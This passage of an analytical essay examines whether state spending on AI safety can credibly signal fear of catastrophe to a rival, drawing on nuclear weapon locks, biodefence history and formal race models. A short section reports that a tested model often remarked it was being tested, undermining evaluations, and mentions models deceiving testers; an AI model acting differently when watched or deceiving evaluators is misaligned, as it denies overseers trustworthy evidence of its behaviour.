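A fearful state that spends only the minimum needed to prove its fear faces this problem. In one of the earlier examples, that minimum is about 1 above its baseline of 12. That extra 1 would convince a rival that worked through the model. But a rival that reacted like Quek's receivers would probably not notice it, and the state might have to spend well above the minimum to be believed.

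Participants in 2017 knew that the scale stopped at 10, but analysts in Beijing have no similar benchmark for an extremely costly safety programme. AI Forge's budget is large for a university department but tiny beside other federal spending on AI, so the signal could look serious or half-hearted depending on which comparison an analyst makes.

### From participants to governments

The closest test with real politicians is a survey experiment by Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), which compared decision makers from the Knesset, Israel's parliament, with the public. Sunk costs and tied hands both affected how resolved the sender seemed to each group. This partly answers the objection that we can learn nothing about governments from online volunteers.

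However, how credible the politicians found a signal varied with their general outlook on foreign policy, not with their political or military experience. If officials elsewhere are similar, the same safety budget could persuade one minister but not another, even if both had read the same intelligence. A fearful state would then need to know who was reading its budget as well as how much to spend.

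Real governments also face a harder task than any of these participants did. Quek kept the 2017 story bare to isolate the effect of cost. X and Z had no real names, history or known military strength. Participants judged their quarrel as bystanders, whereas Beijing's analysts work for one of the parties. Those analysts also have to estimate what a safety programme costs and what it is worth to the state paying for it, while Quek told participants the cost and gave the signal no other use.

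All of these experiments were also about threats, and mistakes have different consequences when a signal is meant to reassure. A state that believes an empty threat may give up territory it could have kept, and one that ignores a real threat may end up at war. A state that believes a false reassurance about AI slows down while its rival races, and one that ignores a true reassurance loses the chance of mutual restraint. A government that fears falling behind more than it values restraint will want stronger evidence than people asked for in these experiments. The laboratory tests of Kydd's theory deal with reassurance directly, but their participants were not risking their countries' security.

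### Locks on nuclear weapons

In a few historical cases, rivals watched each other pay for protection. The case AI researchers cite most often is the permissive action link, a lock that prevents a nuclear weapon from detonating unless someone enters the right code.

President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons in Europe. Some of the weapons were on bases where allied pilots would have flown them to their targets, and only a few American guards were there to stop anyone from using them without permission. The locks protect against such unauthorised use, while other devices are mainly responsible for keeping a warhead from detonating in a fire or a crash.

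The locks were also militarily convenient. Without them, a president who wanted firm control over the weapons would have had to keep the weapons in central storage or bring them home. With locks, the weapons could stay spread out among the allies, ready for use at short notice. Kennedy had good reason to fear losing control of the weapons, but a president who cared only about readiness could have wanted the same locks.

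In December 1962, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the locks on American nuclear weapons in a public speech. American officials wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks and hoped it would install something similar. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats the episode as a case of making a competitor safer out of self-interest. An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans whatever Soviet leaders thought of American intentions.

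The Soviet Union developed its own locks and codes, which shows that Soviet leaders saw the value of such controls. But they had always kept a tight hold on their warheads, partly because they distrusted their own officers, and the episode does not show that they took the American locks as a sign of fear or goodwill. It is therefore better evidence that rivals will copy a useful safeguard than that they will infer its builder's motives.

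Later episodes were less friendly. In the 1990s China asked for help with the locks, and the United States refused, partly for fear of revealing too much about how its weapons worked. After 2001 it helped Pakistan, nominally an ally, to guard its arsenal, but the *New York Times* reported in 2007 that Pakistani officials suspected American technology in their warheads might contain a hidden switch for turning the weapons off. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has studied when states share nuclear safeguards, emphasises trust between the two sides' scientists, because complicated safeguards cannot be passed on through a blueprint alone. RAND similarly concludes that earlier contact between experts can be critical to cooperation.

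The comparison with AI works best for control. Commanders will be more willing to field a warhead or an AI agent if they can be sure it will act only on orders. Heads of government also want to make sure that nobody below them can use either one without permission, and fearful and ambitious states can both want such control.

The comparison with warhead locks fails because much of alignment consists of training that changes the model itself and can make it more useful. A lock does not make a warhead more powerful, and engineers can remove it and test it separately. RAND warns that helping China with AI safety might also help it advance its capabilities, and suggests that risk management and incident reporting would be safer subjects for cooperation than technical work. A warhead also can't learn to get around its lock, so rivals could not infer from a government's spending on locks in 1962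 whether it feared a weapon with aims of its own.

### Defence against germs

Biological defence is a less comfortable precedent, because the spending pushed a rival's beliefs in the wrong direction. In November 1969 President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons programme. The order implementing his decision banned offensive development and required the destruction of existing stockpiles, but allowed defensive research to continue, according to the Arms Control Association's *Biological Threat Assessment*.

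A review in Issues in Science and Technology notes that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 prohibits the development of biological weapons but doesn't mention research, which can serve defence or attack. In *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*, Christian Enemark describes a wide grey area between permitted and prohibited activity. He thinks projects such as equipping hospitals or monitoring the spread of disease give little cause for suspicion. He finds "threat assessment" less credibly defensive because it involves exploring how someone might turn a microbe into a weapon. Researchers may even create new pathogens to help prepare defences against them.

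Officials in the Soviet biological weapons programme thought American biodefence was a cover for making weapons, and this belief helped keep their own programme going in breach of the Biological Weapons Convention. Ken Alibek was deputy director of Biopreparat, the agency that did much of the Soviet work. He later wrote that he had believed in a hidden American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991 and found no sign of one.

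The belief was also convenient for the people who held it, because those best placed to interpret American biodefence for the Soviet leadership would have lost their programmes if they had found it harmless. *Pathogens as Weapons* (Koblentz 2003) recounts how General Yury Kalinin, the head of Biopreparat, protected his agency when Mikhail Gorbachev secretly ordered it in May 1990 to halt its weapons research. Kalinin inserted a loophole that let funding continue, then kept the order from the directors of Biopreparat's institutes. The American ambassador at the time thought the Kremlin's leaders probably did not know everything that was going on. Saying that "Moscow" misread American biodefence therefore overlooks the difference between the leadership and the officials who interpreted it for them.

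Biopreparat's managers may also have assumed that the Americans behaved as they did themselves. Biopreparat was officially a civilian organisation, so they knew from their own work that an innocent label could hide a weapons programme.

Washington made the opposite mistake. The United States admitted in an official 1970 review that it had no useful intelligence on Soviet production and stockpiling. It and its allies then underestimated the programme for nearly two decades. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. According to Koblentz, Pasechnik's information led British and American intelligence to double their estimates of the number of Soviet facilities.

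American conduct gave rivals some grounds for doubt. In 1975 a congressional investigation found that CIA scientists had kept a small stock of toxins that Nixon's decision required them to destroy. In 2001 journalists revealed classified projects in which the CIA and the Pentagon were developing limited offensive capabilities to study defences. The agencies had not reported some of this work to the National Security Council or included it in the country's annual declarations to the United Nations. Even a foreign government that trusted the president completely could have doubted whether his agencies were doing what he said.

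#### What a large defensive budget hides

Defending against a biological attack costs far more than preparing one. By 2003 the Pentagon had spent over $250 million on vaccinating soldiers against anthrax alone, and only a small fraction had completed the course. American intelligence estimated that Iraq's entire biological weapons programme cost $100 million to $200 million. In 1999 a Pentagon agency spent just $1.6 million building a small plant that could have produced biological agents.

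A defensive country therefore needs a large budget, which can easily conceal something else. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group critical of the American programme, put the cost of the biodefence effort that followed the attacks of 2001 at $50 billion to $60 billion. Even at the upper estimate of its cost, a programme like Iraq's would have taken up 0.4% of the lower figure, so a rival that knew the American total to the nearest billion could not have ruled out such a programme.

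Critics of that expansion have suggested that it provoked the danger it was supposed to reduce. Milton Leitenberg, whose book is reviewed in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that it may motivate other states to pursue biological weapons. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says only that American biodefence research appears to be encouraging more biodefence research elsewhere. Neither claim shows what any particular government concluded from the spending.

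A rival's public accusations don't establish what it believes. During its invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia accused the United States of supporting biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. Russian officials may have believed this, or they may have found it useful to say. A state can make an accusation, like a declaration of fear, whether or not it is sincere, so an analyst should be just as slow to treat it as evidence of belief.

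Governments sometimes underestimate their rivals' weapons programmes. The United States failed to grasp the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and before the Gulf War of 1991 its intelligence agencies also missed Iraq's main production plant at al-Hakam. By 2003 they had made the opposite error and credited Iraq with an active programme larger than the one they had missed. During the Second World War, the Allies greatly overestimated Germany's effort, although Hitler had forbidden the development of biological weapons, and their fear drove them to start crash programmes of their own. Koblentz attributes these misjudgements to secrecy and dual-use technology, which leave intelligence agencies with little reliable information and may lead governments to plan for the worst case.

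#### Testing dangerous models

AI evaluation has much in common with biological threat assessment. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, testers have to get its best performance. A state that does this well learns which methods work and how to get more out of the model, and its cyber forces could use both. When the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra without OpenAI's standard safeguards, it was measuring a danger, but a suspicious foreign intelligence service could have described the same work as research into automated attacks.

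Safety spending could make a state look less fearful if rivals think ambitious states are more likely to fund it. Suppose analysts in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that Washington is fearful, and that 50% of fearful states and 60% of ambitious ones would run a large programme to test models' offensive abilities. If they see such a programme, their estimate falls to about 26%. A programme to make models explain their reasoning would be less likely to have this effect, because it is harder to mistake for preparation for an attack.

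The biological weapons case is an imperfect guide to AI for two reasons. First, a treaty bans biological weapons, so a state that wants them needs a cover, and a defensive laboratory is an obvious one. No treaty stops a state from building powerful AI. Second, the Trump administration openly says that it wants dependable AI to win, so Beijing can suspect an ambitious motive without uncovering a secret programme.

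AI researchers can do more than biologists to show what their work is for, because much of the research on interpretability and alignment is safe enough to publish. Biologists can't responsibly publish instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, even to prove that they were working on a vaccine. Scientists in Beijing can run the published AI methods on their own models to learn whether the research is real and whether it also makes models more capable, but they would still have to judge why Washington paid for it.

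## When safety research lets a state race faster

Analysts in Beijing may never find out why Washington pays for safety research, but they can ask what it will do with the results. Washington could develop AI at the same pace with less danger, or speed up until the danger is as great as before. Beijing would gain from a safer American programme, but could end up worse off if that programme only became faster.

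### Half the hazard, twice the speed

In a simple example, again with invented numbers, the chance that a state's AI programme causes a catastrophe is its hazard multiplied by its speed. At speed 1 the state will take ten years to build a system that could dominate its rivals, and at speed 2 it will take five. The hazard is 10% and the state will accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, so it goes at speed 1.

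Research then halves the chance of catastrophe at speed 1, from 10% to 5%. If the state stays at that speed, its rival is safer too, because a catastrophe would harm both. But if the state still accepts a 10% chance, it can double its speed, leaving the rival no safer than before and with half the time to respond.

| | Hazard | Speed | Chance of catastrophe | Time for the rival to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
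| Before the research | 10% | 1 | 10% | 10 years |
| After it, at the same speed | 5% | 1 | 5% | 10 years |
| After it, at a somewhat higher speed | 5% | 1.5 | 7.5% | 6.7 years |
| After it, at double the speed | 5% | 2 | 10% | 5 years |

How a state responds to a lower hazard depends on what was limiting its speed. The state in the last row doubles its speed because only the danger of catastrophe had been holding it back, which makes it a fearful state. An ambitious state ignores the danger and already goes as fast as its money, computers and engineers allow, so a lower hazard gives it no new reason to hurry. Beijing therefore has more reason to expect Washington to speed up if Washington's fear is genuine.

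Constraints other than fear of catastrophe can also slow an ambitious state, and some safety research eases them. Better control, for example, would have spared OpenAI the interruption to its training run. Analysts therefore have to ask which constraint a given piece of research would ease. Hegseth accepts the risks of imperfect alignment in his memorandum, which suggests that fear of catastrophe isn't slowing the Pentagon much. Unreliable systems may be slowing it, since DARPA expects AI Forge to speed up adoption.

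### When safer technology causes more disasters

In the example, the chance of catastrophe never rises above its original level. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary paper on races for risky technologies, presents a model in which it can. Two states race to be the first to gain a strategic advantage from a new technology. Each has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. A state can deploy the most capable version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait. The most capable version is the most likely to win the race, but also the most likely to cause a disaster. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

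A state gets 0 if it wins and −*e* if it loses, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Here *e* measures the enmity between the states and lies between 0 and 1, so each would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

In one of the paper's examples, one state is at level 2, the other is at level 1, and enmity is low, at 0.3. If deploying the most capable version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can settle on waiting. If the laggard then catches up, they deploy only the weaker version. If the risk is below about 17%, both immediately deploy the most capable version they have.

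If safety research cuts that risk from 22% to 15%, the model's rules imply that the chance of the race ending in disaster rises from about 4% to about 16%. Each attempt is safer, but the states now make attempts they would previously have avoided. Even if the research cut the risk to 5%, the overall chance of disaster would be about 5%, slightly higher than the original 4%.

The result depends on low enmity. When enmity is 0.6, the states keep deploying their most capable versions even at higher levels of risk, so the research has less caution to undo. Stafford and colleagues conclude that safety research is more likely to reduce the overall danger between bitter rivals than between mild ones. If Washington and Beijing would deploy their AI regardless of the risk, making it safer would benefit both.

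A state that falls behind can also be dangerous. If enmity is high and its less advanced technology has a reasonable chance of working, it may deploy early because it has little other hope of winning. It would be more careful if it caught up, because it could then get the same performance at less risk. American safety research that widened the country's lead could therefore make Beijing more reckless, which would give Washington a reason to deploy before Beijing caused a disaster. But a laggard with almost no chance of winning gives up, and the risk is often lowest then.

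These findings largely hold when the paper adds more states, removes the perfectly safe level, or lets a disaster harm only the state that causes it. But the model assumes that states become safer by waiting, at a rate they can't change. It shows what states might do with better safety knowledge, but not whether they would pay for it.

### What racers know about each other

In the model in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023), each state starts with some capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its technology will work without a disaster if it wins. The safety it chooses lowers its performance by the same amount.

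The "decisiveness" of a race determines how much a lead in performance matters. At a decisiveness of zero, winning is pure luck. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 62% of the time at a decisiveness of 5, and 88% of the time at 20. States usually take more risks in decisive races because cutting corners is more likely to help them win.

In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capability. The leader's safety is then the gap between their capabilities divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader chooses a safety of 50%. If the gap is 0.09, it chooses 10%, and a disaster is nine times as likely as success. So knowing each other's capability leads states to take more care when their capabilities are far apart and less when they are close.

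Secrecy is also dangerous, because a state that wrongly believes it is behind may gamble. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that by the time the United States discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In their simulations, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6.

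A safety programme can reveal a state's progress in AI. Analysts who read that Washington wants sandboxes for automated scientists may conclude that the United States has such systems or expects them soon. This conclusion could reassure Beijing if it had feared something more advanced. But in a close race that a small lead would decide, it could persuade Beijing to spend less on safety.

A state's fear also doesn't determine how careful it will be. In the same model, a state that dreads a disaster chooses less safety against a careless rival than against an equally cautious one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found a related problem when they simulated developers who divide computing power between safety and performance. Cheaper computing for the developer who expects a disaster to do more harm often did less for overall safety than the same help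 for its rival. The less cautious rival cut back on safety to keep up, and the cautious developer could not always compensate. A very large subsidy avoided this because the rival could no longer compete, which left the winner free to be careful.

### Less time for safety work

Developing AI faster can also increase the hazard itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a state that develops AI twice as fast has half as long to study the systems at each level of ability before better ones replace them. Competition also draws people and AI labour from safety work to making systems more capable.

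In the hazard example, the state doubled its speed, assuming the hazard would stay at 5%. If the rush pushed the hazard back up to 7.5%, the chance of catastrophe at speed 2 would be 15%. The rival would then have less time and be in more danger than before the research.

Supporters of racing reply that researchers may need advanced systems to learn how to align them, and that those systems could eventually do much of the research themselves. Slowing down would then delay safety work too. But access to better systems doesn't guarantee enough time to study them, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that nobody knows how much work the hardest problems will take.

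They also argue that much safety research is useful only to a state that can stop. An evaluation may show that a new model deceives its testers, but a government that deploys the model anyway gains little from knowing this. Beijing could reasonably ask what Washington does after a model fails a test, since a large testing budget would not make either country much safer if Washington did nothing with the results.

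### Fear as a reason to go first

If a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's, fear of catastrophe can make it want to move first. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, compares a state's prospects if it deploys powerful AI first with its prospects if it lets a rival go first. If the AI is safe, the first to deploy wins a prize, *V*, and the other gets nothing. If it isn't, both suffer ruin, *D*. Deployment costs *I*, and the probability that the AI is safe is π.

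When both states' systems are equally safe, ruin is equally likely whichever state goes first, so *D* drops out of the comparison. A state goes first once π*V* exceeds *I*, however terrible the ruin would be.

Let *I* be 50 and *D* be 1,000, and let both states' systems have an 80% chance of being safe. Washington goes first if the prize is worth more than 62.5. But deployment is worthwhile in itself only if the prize exceeds 312.5, because a 20% chance of losing 1,000 adds an expected loss of 200. Between those values, Washington deploys at an expected loss because it expects to do worse by letting Beijing go first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

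| Chance that American AI is safe | Chance that Chinese AI is safe | Washington goes first if the prize exceeds | Deployment is worthwhile in itself if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 62.5 | 312.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 55.6 | 166.7 |
| 90% | 80% | Nothing: it goes first even for a worthless prize | 166.7 |

Safety research does far more good than harm when both states benefit from it, as in the second row. Washington is willing to deploy slightly sooner, but the chance of ruin halves and the suicide region is less than half as wide.

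The outcome is very different if only Washington's systems improve. Even if the prize is worthless, Washington loses 50 by deploying first, plus an average of 100 from its 10% chance of ruin. If it lets Beijing go first, its expected loss is 200. Washington therefore deploys to prevent a more dangerous Chinese deployment. Tan calls the reduction in expected ruin, here 100, the "saviour premium".

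An ambitious state with equally safe systems would give no weight to ruin and would wait until the prize was worth more than 55.6, whereas the fearful state goes first even when there is nothing to win. The premium also grows with *D*, so an accident that made Washington more afraid could make it hurry more. Washington needs only to believe that its systems are safer. Beijing may believe the same about its own, and although at least one of them would be wrong, both would then have a reason to go first.

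Tan's conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Suppose Washington thinks Beijing might wait too. If Washington waits, it can expect to lose 200 times the probability that Beijing deploys. If it goes first and the prize is worthless, it still loses 150. In that case, Washington should wait if it puts the probability below 75%. Tan acknowledges a finding by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND that mutual restraint can be stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. In the RAND model, however, states choose whether to race before a race has begun, while Tan's states are already in one.

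The model also takes each state's safety as given, so it can't show how much a fearful state would spend to improve its safety. But it does show that proof of one state's fear could worry its rival. Beijing would gain less from learning that Washington was afraid if Washington feared Chinese AI most.

### Fear and ambition together

If ambition means a desire to lead or dominate, a government can be highly fearful, highly ambitious, both, or neither.

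| Fear | Ambition | Why it would fund safety research | Would it slow down if its rival did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | To avoid a catastrophe | Probably, unless it trusts only itself to build AI safely |
| High | High | To win without causing a catastrophe | Perhaps, if the danger outweighed the prize |
| Low | High | To make its AI more useful | No |
| Low | Low | To prevent ordinary failures | It has little reason to race, but little reason to be careful either |

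The Manhattan Project is a well-known case of people who feared a catastrophe and carried on. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realised that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans. The fear rested on flawed calculations, but Stafford and colleagues write that the physicists remained worried until the first test in 1945. The United States pressed ahead partly because it feared that Germany would build a bomb first. A German spy who learned of the physicists' fear would have had no reason to expect them to stop. The case is imperfect because the officials who made the decisions may not have shared the scientists' fear. Germany had also surrendered by the time of the test, so fear of a German bomb can't fully explain why the work continued.

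A government with no wish to dominate anyone could reach the same decision. If it was sure its rival would be careless, it might decide that it could only avoid a catastrophe by building the technology itself. Tan finds this reasoning in public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have presented their companies as a safeguard against less responsible developers. A government could easily think the same way about a foreign power.

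Suppose Beijing knew for certain that Washington was fearful. The analysts estimate that out of 100 fearful governments, 40 would race because they also want to dominate, 15 would race because they trust only themselves, and 45 would slow down if Beijing did. In the earlier race example, a fearful Beijing needed more than a 45% chance of restraint from Washington before it would slow down, so it would still race.

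A promise about speed would address the problem more directly. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn in which companies race to build AGI. They may keep racing even when the expected value of AGI is negative, because a catastrophe caused by another company would harm them anyway. But if one company can credibly commit to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors slow down too, and all of them can be better off. A state that only funds safety research has made just the first part of that commitment and can still move as fast as it likes.

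### Safety without trust

Beijing can benefit from Washington's safety research without knowing why Washington funds it. As long as the speed stayed the same in the hazard example, the research halved the danger to both states, whether Washington feared a catastrophe or merely wanted better weapons. American officials reasoned similarly when they hoped that the Soviet Union would copy their warhead locks.

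Beijing may even gain when Washington uses some of the improvement to go faster. At speed 1.5, the chance of catastrophe fell from 10% to 7.5%, but Beijing lost about 3.3 years in which to respond. If Beijing values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000, the lower risk is worth 25 to it. If it values each year at 5, the lost time is worth about 17, so it gains overall. If it values each year at 10, the lost time is worth about 33, and it would have preferred that Washington had never done the research. A government that fears American domination more than an accident will value those years more highly.

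Sharing the results would help in Tan's model, because Washington has no saviour premium if it believes that Chinese systems are equally safe. But Beijing would have to use the methods, and Washington would have to believe it had. Stafford and colleagues are more cautious about sharing, because a small improvement in safety might persuade both states to deploy a system they had been avoiding. They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share their work until it can reduce the danger substantially. Researchers could also focus on making a less powerful version safer, to give both governments a reason to choose it over the more dangerous one.

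## Which spending an ambitious state would refuse

Beijing could welcome Washington's safety research without trusting Washington, but it would want evidence about Washington's motives before slowing down. For each item in the safety budget, Beijing's analysts can ask whether an ambitious government would buy it even if nobody were watching. If so, the item belongs to the baseline, *a*, and they should disregard it. If not, the item is excess spending, although an ambitious government might still buy it to deceive Beijing if being believed were worth more than the cost.

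The analysts can put this question to the research itself and to the terms on which the government pays for it.

### Seven kinds of research

| Research | Would an ambitious state buy it with nobody watching? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | Yes | It makes models easier to command and to sell |
| Robustness | Yes | Systems have to keep working under attack |
| Control of deployed agents | Yes | Staff can delegate long jobs without checking every step |
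| Interpretability | Mostly | Operators can find faults and certify systems, though they don't need a full account of how a model works |
| Evaluation of dangerous capabilities | Mostly | Tests show what its own models and foreign ones could do in an attack, but it has less use for a test that could only tell it to stop |
| Methods for verifying agreements | In part | It wants to watch its rivals but not to let them watch it |
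| Alignment of systems far beyond today's | Only if it expects such systems and doubts that it could control them | A state that loses control of a superintelligence can't use it to dominate anyone |

Experts from both countries have publicly endorsed the commercial case for controlling agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes doubts about agents' reliability and security as leading bottlenecks to adoption, so it calls progress on these problems "as much an enabler of innovation as a safeguard". The contributors include researchers at OpenAI, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, so an analyst in either capital can assume that the other government has heard the argument.

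Some evaluation work that looks more like a product of fear would also be useful to a government that isn't afraid. Bengio and colleagues recount that when Apollo Research tested Anthropic's Claude 4.6, the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. A government worried about losing control would pay to solve this problem, but so would one that merely buys a lot of AI, because it needs models that also behave well outside tests.

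### The state that expects superintelligence

Research on aligning AI systems far more capable than today's looks like the table's best evidence that a state is fearful. The research has no customers yet, and a government that expected AI to remain an ordinary tool would see no return on it.

An ambitious government that expects superintelligence would see things differently because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a decisive strategic advantage requires that somebody remain in control of the leading systems. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) also treats alignment as something a racing state needs. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, and want the world to be able to halt AI development because they think superintelligence built soon would probably escape human control. But they also say that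 if the US government raced for unilateral control of AI worldwide, it would have to keep its lead, turn it into a decisive advantage, and avoid building misaligned systems along the way.

Role-playing exercises offer a little evidence that people who are trying to win want alignment. *Intelligence Rising* is a game about an AI race between countries. According to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), participants who play the Chinese government tend to prioritize aligned AI, and when China wins, the players have often reduced the safety risks as far as they could. The players are imagining what a government would do, so this is weak evidence about Beijing, but it suggests that they see no conflict between alignment and winning.

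A government would want this research only if it believed that such systems are coming and will be hard to control. Unlike spending on robustness, heavy spending on this research is therefore decent evidence that somebody in power takes the danger seriously. But a fearful state would also give up some advantage to avoid the danger, while a government that plans to align a superintelligence and use it to dominate its rivals may not intend to give up anything.

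An ambitious state has less reason to want research on when to stop than research on how to succeed. Barnett and Scher ask for a safety plan that would let a project either build aligned AI or notice safely that its approach was too dangerous. Suppose a government spends 5 on building aligned systems and another 5 on working out what evidence should make it stop. If it would never stop, it wastes most of the second 5, though some warnings might help it fix a fault and carry on. Spending on when to stop is therefore more revealing. But this research probably costs little compared with stopping, so an ambitious state could fund it to fake an interest.

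### Watching and being watched

Verification methods would let one government check another's claims about its AI, such as how much computing power it used to train a model. A government that hopes for an agreement to hold back on AI has a reason to fund them. An ambitious government would also want many of them, because they would help it catch a rival that cheated.

A fearful state and an ambitious one would disagree about where to install the equipment. Washington gains useful intelligence from a device that counts the chips at work in a Chinese data centre, but the same device in an American data centre gives that kind of intelligence to Beijing. An ambitious Washington would therefore pay to develop the device and refuse to have it at home. Beijing should infer little about Washington's motives from American research on verification until Washington lets somebody use the results on American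 AI.

Even an honest government has reasons to hesitate. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, note that inspectors who count chips may also learn how the chips are secured. A partner who helps design the verification equipment could hide a backdoor in it and later use that to feign compliance. They suggest developing such equipment in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw.

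The Open Skies Treaty managed a similar problem. It let members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. Bengio and colleagues hope that special hardware will let states prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information. If the hardware works, an honest government will have less reason to refuse inspection, but one that means to cheat will have as much reason as before, so a refusal will be more suspicious than it is now.

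### What rivals can share cheaply

Bucknall and colleagues mainly wanted to know which safety research would let rivals work together without strengthening each other. For each of four areas, they considered whether joint work would advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival in particular, expose sensitive information or give a partner a chance to do harm.

| Area | Why sharing may be safe | What could go wrong |
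|---|---|---|
| Verification | It mostly confirms claims and does not improve systems | Inspections expose hardware and security, and a partner may plant backdoors |
| Protocols and best practices | They write down what everyone already knows | States may bend international standards to their own interests |
| Infrastructure | General testing software reveals few secrets | Shared computers could train harmful systems |
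| Evaluations | Measuring a system doesn't directly improve it | Methods that draw out a model's best performance can help a rival, and tests of cyberattacks may reveal national secrets |

They judged verification and protocols to be less challenging than the other two. They did not rate robustness, interpretability or alignment separately, but they cited reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT, as a safety technique that also improves performance.

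Bengio and colleagues write that agreeing on AI safety priorities and sharing much of the resulting research often serves every party "at little to no competitive cost". They compare this to Boeing and Airbus's cooperation on aviation safety. The two companies still compete for sales. This advice is useful to governments that want to cooperate, but it is less useful to those that want to prove their intentions, because an ambitious state will also share research that doesn't weaken its competitive position. The safest subjects for joint research therefore reveal the least about a state's intentions.

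### A third of the budget

The size of its safety budget is the simplest commitment a government can announce. In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers proposed, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, that companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. They wanted to reduce the risks, and their proposal may be a good way to do that. A government that adopted it would probably also cite the spending as proof that it was concerned about those risks.

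Suppose a government spends 3 billion dollars a year on AI research, so the rule requires 1 billion for safety. An ambitious government with the same total would have spent 600 million on dependable AI for its own purposes, so the rule makes it spend only 400 million more on safety than it would have chosen. If it would have spent 900 million, the difference is 100 million. Neither difference is large compared with the value of persuading a rival to slow down, so an ambitious government that expected to be believed would adopt the rule.

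The government can also raise safety to one third of its AI spending in different ways. If it now spends 600 million on safety and 2.4 billion on making AI more capable, it could move 400 million from capability research to safety, which would cut capability research by a sixth. Or it could leave the 2.4 billion alone and double safety spending to 1.2 billion, a third of the new total of 3.6 billion. An ambitious government would prefer the second way, because the extra 600 million wouldn't slow its capability research and Beijing would see the same one-third share in both cases.

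In the United States, a rule that applied only to the government would barely affect the race. Federal agencies spend roughly 3.3 billion dollars on AI research each year, and a third of that is 1.1 billion. Bengio and colleagues write that total investment in AI this year is on course to exceed the output of one of the world's 30 largest economies, and most of the leading American systems come from companies. A rule that also covered those companies would be a far greater burden on an ambitious state, because it could divert effort from the work that produces the lead.

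### Computing power and people

An ambitious state should mind losing time more than a fearful one, though the two may value a billion dollars equally. A government can give up time by moving chips and researchers from training new models to safety work.

Suppose developers need 100,000 chips for eight months to train their next model. If the government moves 20,000 of the chips to safety research and the rest work at the same rate, training will take ten months. The state spends hardly any more money, but it gets the model two months later.

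An ambitious Washington would accept a two-month delay if Beijing responded by slowing down for six months, because it would gain four months on its rival. Beijing can protect itself by slowing down only as much as Washington does. If both slow down for two months, an ambitious Washington gains nothing on Beijing, while a fearful one gets the extra time it wanted for both. The two governments could repeat the exchange in small steps and stop as soon as either one failed to match the other. But a fearful Washington might also refuse if it trusted only itself to build AI safely, so a refusal would not prove that it was unafraid.

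Beijing would find it hard to check what the chips were doing. A developer can return them to ordinary training very quickly, and a safety experiment may involve training a capable model anyway. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying the use of computing power are at an early stage and would probably have to resist physical tampering.

A state can't reassign researchers quite as fast as chips, and losing them to safety work may slow a programme more if skilled people are the scarcer resource. But their safety work could still help the state compete. OpenAI's alignment team, for example, produced InstructGPT.

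### Letting the rival's scientists in

Academics often collaborate on safety research across borders without any government deciding that they should. Bucknall and colleagues report that American and Chinese researchers collaborate more than researchers from any other two countries. In AI safety, Chinese researchers have been Americans' most frequent foreign co-authors since 2017, although most American papers on the subject have no foreign authors. Beijing can't treat the joint papers as evidence of Washington's motives, because university researchers would have published them under an ambitious government too.

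Beijing could learn more about Washington's motives if Washington released something that an ambitious government would keep. Suppose Washington has a method that would lower the chance of a catastrophe in China's programme by one percentage point. The method would also help Chinese developers work faster, which Washington counts as a loss of 6. A fearful Washington that values avoiding a catastrophe at 1,000 gains 10 from the lower risk, for a net gain of 4 even if Beijing draws no conclusion about its motives. An ambitious Washington gives no weight to the risk, so it would share the method only if convincing Beijing that it was fearful were worth more than the 6 it would lose.

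Sharing a safety method distinguishes a fearful state from an ambitious one because a fearful state wants its rival's AI to be safe, whatever the rival thinks of it. This may work only in a narrow range of cases. If the method did little for Chinese developers, an ambitious state would share it too. If it helped them so much that Washington lost 15 by sharing it, a fearful Washington would have a net loss of 5 and would need some further reason to share.

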